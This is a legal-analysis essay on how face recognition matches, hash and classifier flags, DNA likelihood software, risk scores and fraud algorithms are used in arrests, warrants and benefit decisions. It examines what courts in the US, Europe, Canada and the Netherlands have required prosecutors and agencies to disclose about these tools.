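A face search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, which the police call a probe image. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), software then converts the face into a numerical template, scores it against those in a database and returns a list of candidates, usually with the highest score first. The database may contain arrest photos, driving licence photos or, for the company Clearview AI, pictures collected from the internet. A search designed to return a list can return one even if the suspect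 isn't in the database.

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Detroit shop. The state police ran a face recognition search using a poor still from the security video, and Robert Williams, who has no connection to the Chicago case, was ninth on the list of possible matches. A detective put his old licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

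The line-up added almost nothing to the match, because the software had already picked out Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video and the contractor only confirmed that resemblance. The ACLU's *Woodruff amicus* (2024) argues that an identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive".

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match and a line-up that follows directly from it. They need independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

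The brief about suggestive identifications concerned another Detroit arrest. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police accused her of taking part in a carjacking. A detective had requested a face search using footage from a petrol station, and the victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up. The court's opinion in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025) ended her lawsuit in the detective's favour, though the judge wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". This victim had at least spent time with the woman he was trying to identify, but he could still have picked the wrong person, because a face search tends to produce people who resemble the suspect.

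In a Kentucky case, Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in 2024 over a cheque fraud he didn't commit. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit go ahead in November 2026. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, unlike the appeals court that protected Michigan's unemployment officials.

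Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet ruled on his conduct. But if the complaint is right, his department's policy already treated face matches as leads only, and the failure was that nobody enforced that rule. The Kentucky League of Cities' (2025) model policy for police forces contains the same rule.

### What the judge who signs the warrant knows

Meredith also thought a judge might have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. The same problem is central to *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland.

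In February 2024, street cameras recorded a man shooting another man and running towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of that building and enter a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the person's face with Clearview. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the search returned eight photos, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert. Tolbert was on parole, and the detectives believed his registered address was apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

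Detective Michael Legg swore an affidavit to get a search warrant. In it, he said police had "received an identification" through the centre, but he didn't mention facial recognition, the other people in the results, or the report's warning that officers should treat the results as leads and verify them independently. The search turned up a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes.

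In January 2025 the trial judge barred prosecutors from using this evidence and compared the centre to an anonymous informant. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed his order that September because he had not made the necessary findings. He should have decided whether Legg had deliberately or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and whether the affidavit showed probable cause without it. He should also have decided whether Legg had presented an important inference as a fact, which would have stopped the judge who issued the warrant from testing it.

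Prosecutors have since appealed for a second time, and the appeal was still pending in June 2026. In a 2026 brief, the ACLU asks the appeals court to keep the evidence out. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that the trial judge objected that the affidavit hadn't clearly explained the role of the AI-generated identification.

Legg may not have needed to leave anything out. He had footage of the gunman running towards the building and of a similar-looking man using its front door. The detectives had also compared the shop's stills with other pictures of Tolbert. A warrant application that disclosed the face search and described this comparison would probably have had a good chance of being granted. But if the court removes the identification, the affidavit no longer explains why the police chose apartment 1.

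Some warrant applications have allegedly left out evidence that pointed to innocence. In the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon alleges that police didn't tell a magistrate how poor the probe image was, or that a plate-reader search indicated his vehicles weren't in the county around the time of the crime. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, after nearly six months in jail. She says she had never been to North Dakota and that police ignored evidence placing her in Tennessee, according to Agraz's *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026).

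The ACLU's brief counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests that followed mistaken face matches. That number is small compared with the number of searches. Hoodline reports that one Cleveland suburb of about 15,000 people logged 1,377 searches in 2025. But 14 is a minimum, because people who never learn about a search can't report that it was wrong.

### File fingerprints and new images

Technology companies search for images of child sexual abuse by comparing files with images they have already identified. A program turns each file into a short code called a hash. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. Google's staff look at an abusive image once and store its hash, and the software flags any later copy. Google then sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, which passes it to the police.

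American courts disagree about whether an officer who receives such a report may open the file without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, binds the government but not private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search but may not go beyond it. In the cases that follow, no Google employee had opened the defendant's own file.

The Sixth Circuit allowed the warrantless viewing in *United States v. Miller* (2020). It reasoned that the match had made the content virtually certain, so the detective learned nothing important by looking. Miller hadn't challenged the reliability of the hashes. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported only a general category of abuse, and the agent learned what the pictures showed by viewing them. The Google employee had also viewed someone else's copy, not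 Wilson's.

The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but it upheld the conviction because the police had relied in good faith on the law as they understood it. It also thought that a hash match might well justify a warrant. The Second Circuit's approach is the best of the three. An exact match is about as strong as a flag can be, so police should have little trouble getting a warrant, and a judge can check that the report describes an exact match.

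The word "match" covers results that differ in reliability. Some companies use looser fingerprints that still match after someone crops or compresses the image, and these allow more mistakes. An exact match can also repeat a mistake made by the employee who viewed the original image.

A classifier, by contrast, estimates whether a new image shows abuse, based on what it learned from other images. The argument in *Miller* doesn't work here, because nobody has examined an earlier copy. Unless an employee opens the image, police who look at it aren't repeating anyone's search.

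The New York Times reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's groin because a nurse wanted pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and police obtained warrants for his account before concluding that he had committed no crime. The classifier correctly identified the body part in the photos, but its output didn't indicate why he had taken them.

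### How a lead vanishes from the file

Police don't need to cite a flag in court if they can find another reason for the stop, search or arrest. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was collecting licence-plate scans from cameras around the country and using an algorithm to flag suspicious journeys, based on where a car had come from, where it was going and which route it took. Federal agents could then ask local police to look out for the car.

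A local officer who receives such a request can follow the driver until she speeds or fails to signal. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic offence justifies a stop even if the officer wanted to look for drugs. The officer may then question her, ask permission to search or bring in a drug dog. If he finds something, his report can begin with the traffic offence, and the court will ask whether that offence happened. The defence may never learn that an algorithm selected the car, so nobody tests how often the algorithm is wrong. If the officer finds nothing, there is usually no case.

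The Associated Press found that officers called these "whisper stops", and that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its cameras. In one case, a Texas deputy stopped a driver, Alek Schott, supposedly for drifting out of his lane, and deputies searched his truck for over an hour and found nothing. Schott learned only through a lawsuit that federal agents had taken an interest in his trip before the stop.

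The practice may extend beyond travel. In a September 2026 investigation, the news site 404 Media found that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and send leads to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime. Cushing discusses the investigation in *probable cause*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt.

Face searches can also go undisclosed. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 investigation by the Washington Post, which obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the face recognition software. Courts are still deciding what the defence has a right to know about a face match, but defendants who don't know about the search have no reason to ask for that information.

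Judges can exclude evidence when the hidden use of a tool such as a plate reader comes to light, but they disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up a car's past movements. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a deputy who began following a rental car only because it had California plates. The judge held that his warrantless plate-reader search was unconstitutional and suppressed the evidence. Other courts have approved such searches, according to Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026).

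### The police case for using weak leads

Police reply that leads have never had to meet the standard of proof required at trial. Officers have always acted on anonymous calls, rumours and vague descriptions, and a face search may be better than any of these. If officers had to prove a flag's accuracy before responding, a shooter might escape and a victim might bleed to death. Police also argue that criminals would avoid the cameras if court files revealed how the cameras worked.

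Courts have often accepted police reliance on computer records, even when the records were wrong. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held that a warning on the police national computer that a car passenger might be armed could give officers reasonable grounds to arrest him. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police had arrested a man because a database wrongly listed a warrant for him. The US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the mistake was an isolated case of negligence.

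The argument is convincing when acting on the lead does little harm to an innocent person, as when officers drive to an address or check an alibi. It is much weaker when they make an arrest without checking the lead. The passenger in *Hough* might have had a gun, so waiting was dangerous. Osorio's supposed crime was a bad cheque, and a detective had time to find out whether he had been at the bank.

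Software can also cause mistaken stops on a much larger scale than a malicious anonymous caller, who may get one innocent person stopped. A badly chosen threshold can get innocent people stopped every day in every city that uses the system. These mistakes aren't isolated, which weakens the comparison with *Herring*.

The need to protect police methods also does not justify withholding them from the judge who issues a warrant. Police can disclose that software suggested the suspect's name while keeping a camera's location secret, and in Tolbert's case this disclosure would have added one sentence to the affidavit.

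## What the defence may see in criminal cases

A defendant who learns that a face search led the police to him can't tell from that whether the search was reliable. His lawyer may want to know which photograph the police used, who else the software suggested, and whether anyone has tested the software on photographs of that quality. If the evidence comes from a DNA program, an expert may want to read its source code. Prosecutors often don't have this material, and the companies that do may call it a trade secret. Judges have disagreed about whether the defence may see the code of the same DNA program, largely because they disagree about whether the existing tests of it are good enough.

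### Three legal routes

American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that would discredit their own witnesses. The US Supreme Court established this duty in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later extended it to favourable evidence that only the police know about. English prosecutors must similarly disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence.

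The prosecution may not know about a fault in software, and an outside company may hold the records that would reveal it. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), Judge Mawla describes an earlier case in which a man convicted of drunk driving had wanted the data and repair records for the machine that tested his breath. Each recalibration erased the data, and a private company maintained the machines. The court in that case held that the prosecutor's duty to disclose didn't cover a private contractor's documents, so the driver should have demanded them from the company himself.

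A defendant can also ask a judge to order discovery. New Jersey's generous "open-file" rule entitles him to relevant material that the state has gathered, but not to a haphazard search for something useful. If a company holds the material, he can ask for a subpoena ordering the company to produce it.

The third route is the Sixth Amendment right to confront prosecution witnesses, which in practice means cross-examining them at trial. It covers statements that a person made for use as evidence, such as a laboratory report. It isn't well suited to software because it lets the defendant question a person but doesn't provide documents to study.

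### What an expert may ask for

| Material | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Source code, the instructions that programmers write | Whether the program follows its published method, and any adjustments that nobody documented |
| Version and settings | Whether anyone has tested the version used in this case, and where the operator set the threshold |
| Validation studies | How often the system errs, and on what kind of evidence |
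| Error, change and service logs | Known faults, later corrections and skipped maintenance |
| Candidate list behind a match | Who else resembled the suspect, and how close the scores were |
| Operator's notes | Edits to an image, failed searches and the reason for choosing one candidate |

Routine records can matter more than source code, although lawyers fight hardest over the code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court held inadmissible the breath tests from machines that a police officer had calibrated without a required temperature check. Reading the machines' source code would not have revealed the omission. The decision affected more than 20,000 tests.

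### The DNA program in Pickett

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett a few blocks away and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, is designed for small samples and mixtures of several people's DNA, and it reports a likelihood ratio. It identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the gun and the mask.

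Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company and wrote the code, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining him, and the trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Judge Fasciale of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. He held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" for the code can see it. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how an order could protect the company; and anything else particular to the case.

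The prosecution cited 36 validation studies and 18 courts that had already refused to order access to the code. Fasciale found this support less independent than it appeared. Only seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written or co-written six of those and advised on the seventh. Many of the 18 courts had relied on the earliest ruling, from 2012, when there were only two studies, both with Perlin as an author. Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, added that the version of the software used on Pickett's evidence was newer than all the studies.

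That last point seems to me the most damaging, because a programmer can introduce an error into a version that worked well before.

Three weeks later, a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). Cybergenetics had told the court it was unwilling to disclose the code, even under conditions. Matthews (2022), a computer scientist who advises defence lawyers, describes the order as the first from a federal court to require disclosure of TrueAllele's code, and says it also covered outside code libraries the program depended on. But such orders were rare. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that, by the company's count, defence teams had tried and failed 20 times to obtain the code.

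### Trade secrets and protective orders

Perlin's objection to disclosing the code in Pickett's case was commercial. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a competitor who obtained the code could copy what had taken his company years to build. A patent covered the program but didn't reveal the code, so the company's advantage depended on keeping the code secret.

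In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts shouldn't recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases at all. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing business information, and criminal defendants are rarely competitors. Judges can already reject irrelevant requests and restrict what the defence does with the material. If they also recognise a privilege, companies have an incentive to claim it too often, and defendants lose evidence they need.

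One objection to disclosure is that the defendant's expert might be a competitor or might leak the code by accident. Protective orders address both risks. An order typically names the people who may see the material, limits its use to the case, requires lawyers to file under seal anything that quotes it, and makes a breach punishable as contempt of court. Pickett's proposed order also excluded any expert with a commercial interest in competing software. Fasciale pointed out that civil courts often order source code disclosed on similar terms, even in disputes between businesses.

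An order can also be so restrictive that it amounts to a refusal. Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert read the code under video surveillance, on condition that the expert took notes only by hand, surrendered them afterwards and accepted an automatic $1 million liability for any breach. It later dropped the demand for the notes, but not the handwriting rule or the liability. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin himself estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code as well as read it, and to consult specialists in biology and statistics. The New Jersey Appellate Division left the details to the trial judge but recommended a model order from California's federal patent courts, which lets experts print portions of the code and contains no automatic fine.

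Fasciale's test is stricter than Wexler's because the defendant must justify the request before seeing the material. Adams, the defence's expert, did this in a 24-page declaration. A defendant who can't find or pay for such an expert may be unable to justify the request.

### Questioning the programmer instead

New York's highest court took a different view of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield, convicted of a murder in Schenectady, argued that he couldn't confront the evidence against him without the source code. A lower appeals court had ruled in 2019 that the program's report counted as testimony, but that the witness behind it was Perlin, whom the defence could cross-examine. The highest court also rejected Wakefield's claim. It thought the validation studies supported the program, and that he had not explained how its possible weakness with complex mixtures affected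 his own case, where most of the samples contained DNA from two people, one of them the victim.

The second reason is fair, because an error that arises only in four-person mixtures wouldn't help a defendant whose sample had two contributors. The confrontation ruling is harder to accept as a substitute for disclosure. Cross-examination can expose a witness who is lying, biased or careless, but Perlin could not have told the jury about a bug he was unaware of.

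### Reading the code or testing the program

The best example of code review uncovering a problem is the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. Adams examined its code and found that, without notifying the user, the program dropped some DNA locations from its calculation when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Neither the published descriptions nor the validation materials mentioned this. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court in Pickett's case that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. New Jersey's earlier review of a breath-test machine, the Alcotest, also found errors in the code, though the state's Supreme Court let police keep using the machine with corrections.

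STRmix, another DNA program, supports the case for code review less well than defence lawyers often suggest. A coding fault affected 60 criminal cases in Australia, and Heimdahl and Matthews said that 24 needed new likelihood ratios. Fasciale credited independent code reviewers with the discovery in one passage of his ruling, but conceded in another that testing had found the errors first. The developer, STRmix (2021), replied that laboratory analysts had noticed the fault in ordinary use and that its effects were minor. New Jersey's prosecutors asked the court to reconsider and, according to Cybergenetics, argued that testing rather than code review had exposed the problems in both STRmix and the New York program.

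Fasciale also reasoned that testing couldn't settle the matter, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A tester can check a breath test against a blood sample, but nobody can measure the "real" ratio for a smear of DNA on a gun. This is only partly right. If a program calculates its ratios correctly, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons, on average. A tester can take mixtures whose contributors are known and compare them with 100,000 uninvolved people. If far more than 100 of those comparisons produce a ratio of at least 1,000, the program's ratios are too high.

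The method stops working for very large ratios. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), a Third Circuit appeal about DNA on a gun, TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Checking a number that size directly would take trillions of comparisons.

National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) reports that Anderson wanted the source code, but the court considered the independent testing sufficient, partly because five other programs had produced similar ratios from the same evidence. But the results varied widely. The company's expert witness lists them in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, and they range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference. Two versions of one program gave 1,710 and 2.56 trillion.

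All five results pointed towards Anderson. The programs that gave the lowest figures use less of the information in a sample, so those figures aren't necessarily wrong. But the comparison supports the claim that his DNA was on the gun much better than it supports the figure of 11.5 trillion. The comparison is also a good reason to tell the defence exactly which version of a program produced a result.

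Other courts have recently ruled the same way. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, affirmed a robber's convictions in 2025 despite his complaint about TrueAllele's undisclosed code, according to Casemine, a legal research site. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a quadruple murder case, Judge Lemieux of the Superior Court of New Jersey heard 12 days of evidence and argument about STRmix. Defence computer scientists argued that the software could not be called reliable without a full review. Lemieux admitted the DNA evidence and observed that none of these scientists had completed one for the hearing.

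Testing a program is a quicker way than reading its code to find out whether it gives wrong answers on evidence like that in the case, and Cybergenetics lets either side run TrueAllele on its own data. Reading the code is better for finding choices the developers never documented or tracing the cause of a strange result. An expert who can run the version used in the case and read its code can do both, and Adams asked for that access.

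### The people behind a face match

For a face search, the candidate list and the operator's notes are usually more informative than the source code. In November 2019 a man pistol-whipped a shop worker in West New York, New Jersey, and stole $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. They instead sent the raw footage to New York City's police, where a detective chose another still, ran a new search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him out of photo line-ups, though one of them, the manager, had not been there during the robbery.

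Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the first ten candidates with their scores. They refused the rest, which included the source code, error rates, edited versions of the still and the operator's qualifications. The trial judge agreed with the prosecutors, reasoning that the search had produced only a photograph that resembled the robber, that the witnesses' identifications were the grounds for the arrest, and that the New York police were a separate organisation whose records the prosecutors didn't control.

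Judge Mawla rejected both arguments. The New York unit had run the search at New Jersey's request, which made it part of the prosecution team. If the software had suggested the wrong man, the real robber was probably not in the line-up, so the witnesses could only have picked somebody innocent or nobody. Other names on the candidate list might also lead to another suspect. The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to produce all the remaining items but allowed the employees' identifications as evidence.

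Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) describes how little Arteaga gained. He took a plea deal after years in jail awaiting trial, so no jury heard a challenge to the search.

Trial judges then began to treat the 13 items as a checklist. The New Jersey Supreme Court stopped this in June 2026 with *State v. Tybear Miles*, in an opinion by Fasciale, who had since joined the court. The case concerned a shooting in Jersey City. A confidential informant watched street video from nearby, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram name. Police ran the profile picture through face recognition. One search placed Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and another returned five pictures of him as its top five results. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in video stills from before the shooting, but nobody identified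 him as the gunman.

Prosecutors argued that they had used the search only as a lead, would not mention it at trial, and would have found Miles through the informant anyway. The justices unanimously held that the defence must still get the basic facts. These include the software's name and version, published error rates, details of the database and operator, the original and edited photographs, and the matches. Fasciale wrote that a fair trial requires at least this much in most face recognition cases. The state's attorney general had accepted that prosecutors should reveal how they used a search.

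The court refused to order disclosure of the source code for now. The state must first show that the code is proprietary, and Miles must then show a particularized need. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had no expert's report, and his own lawyer said he didn't know how helpful the code would be. A spokesman for the attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling protected investigations from unnecessarily burdensome demands.

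This seems a sensible division. The code might show why one face scored higher than another, but not whether "Fat Daddy" fired the gun. The simpler records already raised a more practical problem, because the state police had no record of the request and the state's public defender said it was very unclear where the search results had come from. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court that police may lower the threshold for investigative searches to fill the list of candidates. A defence lawyer who knows the threshold can ask whether eighth place on that list means anything.

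*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) interprets the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of face recognition in an investigation. Miles already knew about the search, so the justices didn't have to decide what happens when police conceal one. But prosecutors can hardly supply the required minimum without revealing that a search took place. The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts.

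### A secret score at sentencing

Defendants have weaker rights once they are convicted. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. A report for the sentencing judge included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge mentioned Loomis's high scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company would not reveal how the program weighted its inputs.

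In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and couldn't check the secret calculation behind his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court added that a score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn in writing that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as riskier than they were.

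Checking the inputs has limited use. Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but couldn't show the parole board how much it had raised his score, because he didn't know the weights. Warning a judge to be careful with a score doesn't help her decide whether it should have been lower.

### A list of app users

The largest dispute over access to data behind a flag comes from Turkey. After the attempted coup of July 2016, the government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and prosecuted people for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that it said only his movement used. The national intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server and compiled lists of users, one of which included Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher. In March 2017 a court in Kayseri sentenced him to more than six years in prison for belonging to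 an armed terrorist organisation. ByLock was the decisive evidence, though the court also cited his bank account and trade union membership.

That December, Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to the app. Other apps, including a music player, had redirected the phones to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge. Defence lawyers and independent computer experts had already pointed out the problem. The connection records correctly showed that the phones had contacted the server, but not that anyone had opened ByLock. Without the underlying data, an innocent person on the list had little chance of proving that another app had redirected their phone.

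The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yalçınkaya in September 2023, in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*. Turkish judges had refused to give him the raw data or have an independent expert examine the material about him, and had not explained why. The Court accepted that a state may have good reasons to withhold some intelligence data, but said it must then give the accused another effective way to test the evidence, which Turkey had not done. The Court did not decide that he had never used the app.

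More fundamentally, they found that the courts almost automatically treated use of ByLock as proof that a defendant knew a terrorist organisation's aims and intended to join it, both of which Turkish law required for membership. Even perfect access to the data would not have fixed this, because a list of users contains no evidence of what each of them intended. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake on a smaller scale when its software inferred fraud from an unanswered letter.

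About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the European court when it ruled, and it told Turkey to deal with the problem generally rather than case by case. Turkish courts have resisted. In September 2024 the court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025, in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, the European court found the same violations in the cases of 239 more people.

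## Access to the algorithm in benefits and other public decisions

Yüksel Yalçınkaya was fighting a prison sentence, and people on trial have the strongest rights to see the evidence against them. Someone who loses a benefit or a job because of a score has weaker rights, which come from several areas of law. She can usually demand notice of the decision and the reasons for it. Data protection law may entitle her to a copy of the data about her, and sometimes to an explanation of how a computer used it. Anyone can make a freedom of information request, so an agency that releases a document to one requester has in effect released it to everyone, including fraudsters.

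### A care budget that families couldn't check

Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides health care to people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home rather than in an institution. An assessor visits each person once a year and records details such as how much help they need with eating or using the toilet. Software turns the answers into an annual budget. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started from a fixed $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments.

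Idaho cut many of these budgets in 2011 and sent notices that didn't explain why. ACLU lawyers recall that officials called the formula a trade secret, and that within weeks after the claimants sued, a judge ordered officials to disclose it.

The formula rested on poor data. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho wrote in 2016 that the state had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one listed a person's budget as $24 million. The state built the tool from the 733 records that remained, about a fifth of the original set. Its staff estimated that 10% to 15% of people received too little, but the state had never checked. When people could still ask for a human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they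 looked at. That isn't the tool's overall error rate, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask.

American judges decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Winmill had already found the notices inadequate, and a federal appeals court had agreed in 2015. He now ordered Idaho to define its standard for raising a budget, explain any refusal to raise one, and ensure that each person had a competent helper for an appeal. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that its use alone violated due process.

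One of Winmill's rulings concerned a 20-page assessment booklet. Assessors copied scores from it by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let claimants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, so they had no way to prove that an assessor had made a mistake. The publisher feared losing money and argued that secrecy stopped people from preparing their answers. Winmill thought that a protective order and access limited to the relevant pages would remove most of the risk.

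Access to the formula did not quickly lead to a better one. A 2016 settlement required a new system. The ACLU of Idaho, which is on the claimants' side, reports in its case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the state has yet to introduce a fair system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Idaho had meanwhile tried to keep the procedures for a second assessment tool secret, but a federal judge refused to allow it, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023).

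### A score the school district couldn't check either

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, one of the companies that Patti Jo Cahoo sued over Michigan's fraud findings. The software compared students' progress on standardized tests under each teacher with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and 20% to 25% of them left in each of three school years.

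SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never audited the scores. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would have. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a known mistake. Correcting it would have meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could have changed everyone's score.

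Nine teachers and their union sued. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith relied on an older case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for using cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to run their own tests. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case, because a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts disagreed about whether a teacher's effectiveness could be measured this way.

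The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if an agency makes serious employment decisions with a secret algorithm that nobody can check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. This answers the common objection that disclosure would force companies to give up their trade secrets. The company can keep them, but its customer may then be unable to use the product to dismiss people.

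Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal. He wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". On his view, the district could apparently have used a poor measure of teaching as long as teachers could check that their scores were calculated correctly. Winmill, by contrast, held that an unreliable tool was unlawful in itself.

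Smith's opinion allowed the claim about checking the scores to go to trial, but the parties settled before trial, Education Week (2017) reported. The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

Both American cases depended on the loss of something the law treats as property, either a benefit or a job. A flag that leads only to a request for bank statements takes nothing away, so the claimant can demand little under due process at that stage.

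### Photographs matched by an undisclosed method

*Barre v. Canada* (2022) concerned two women whom Canada had accepted as refugees from Somalia. The government later asked a tribunal to cancel their status because photographs of them resembled those of two Kenyan citizens who had entered Canada on study permits. Officials would not say how they had found the matching photographs. The women suspected face recognition software, possibly Clearview AI's, and cited research that found such software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

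The tribunal accepted the officials' argument that privacy legislation protected their investigative methods. It compared the photographs itself, found them very similar and cancelled the women's status. Canada's Federal Court set that decision aside and ordered a new hearing because the tribunal had not properly examined whether the legislation supported the claim of secrecy.

This was right, because the tribunal needed to know how the officials had searched before it could decide what the resemblance proved. If software had picked out the photographs because they looked alike, a tribunal member who also saw the resemblance added as little evidence as the contractor who chose Robert Williams from the Detroit line-up. But the Federal Court did not order the officials to disclose their method, and it did not find that they had used Clearview.

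### A fraud system that the judges couldn't assess

A system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let the Dutch government pool its records on people to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data. A risk model gave each case points for certain indicators, with more points for the less probable ones, and flagged cases whose total exceeded a threshold. Analysts at a government inspectorate then checked the flagged cases and could file a risk report. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned about it.

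Several campaign groups challenged the law, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour. It turned away two writers who had joined the case as individuals, because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data. The court therefore ruled on the law in general, not on whether any particular flag was wrong.

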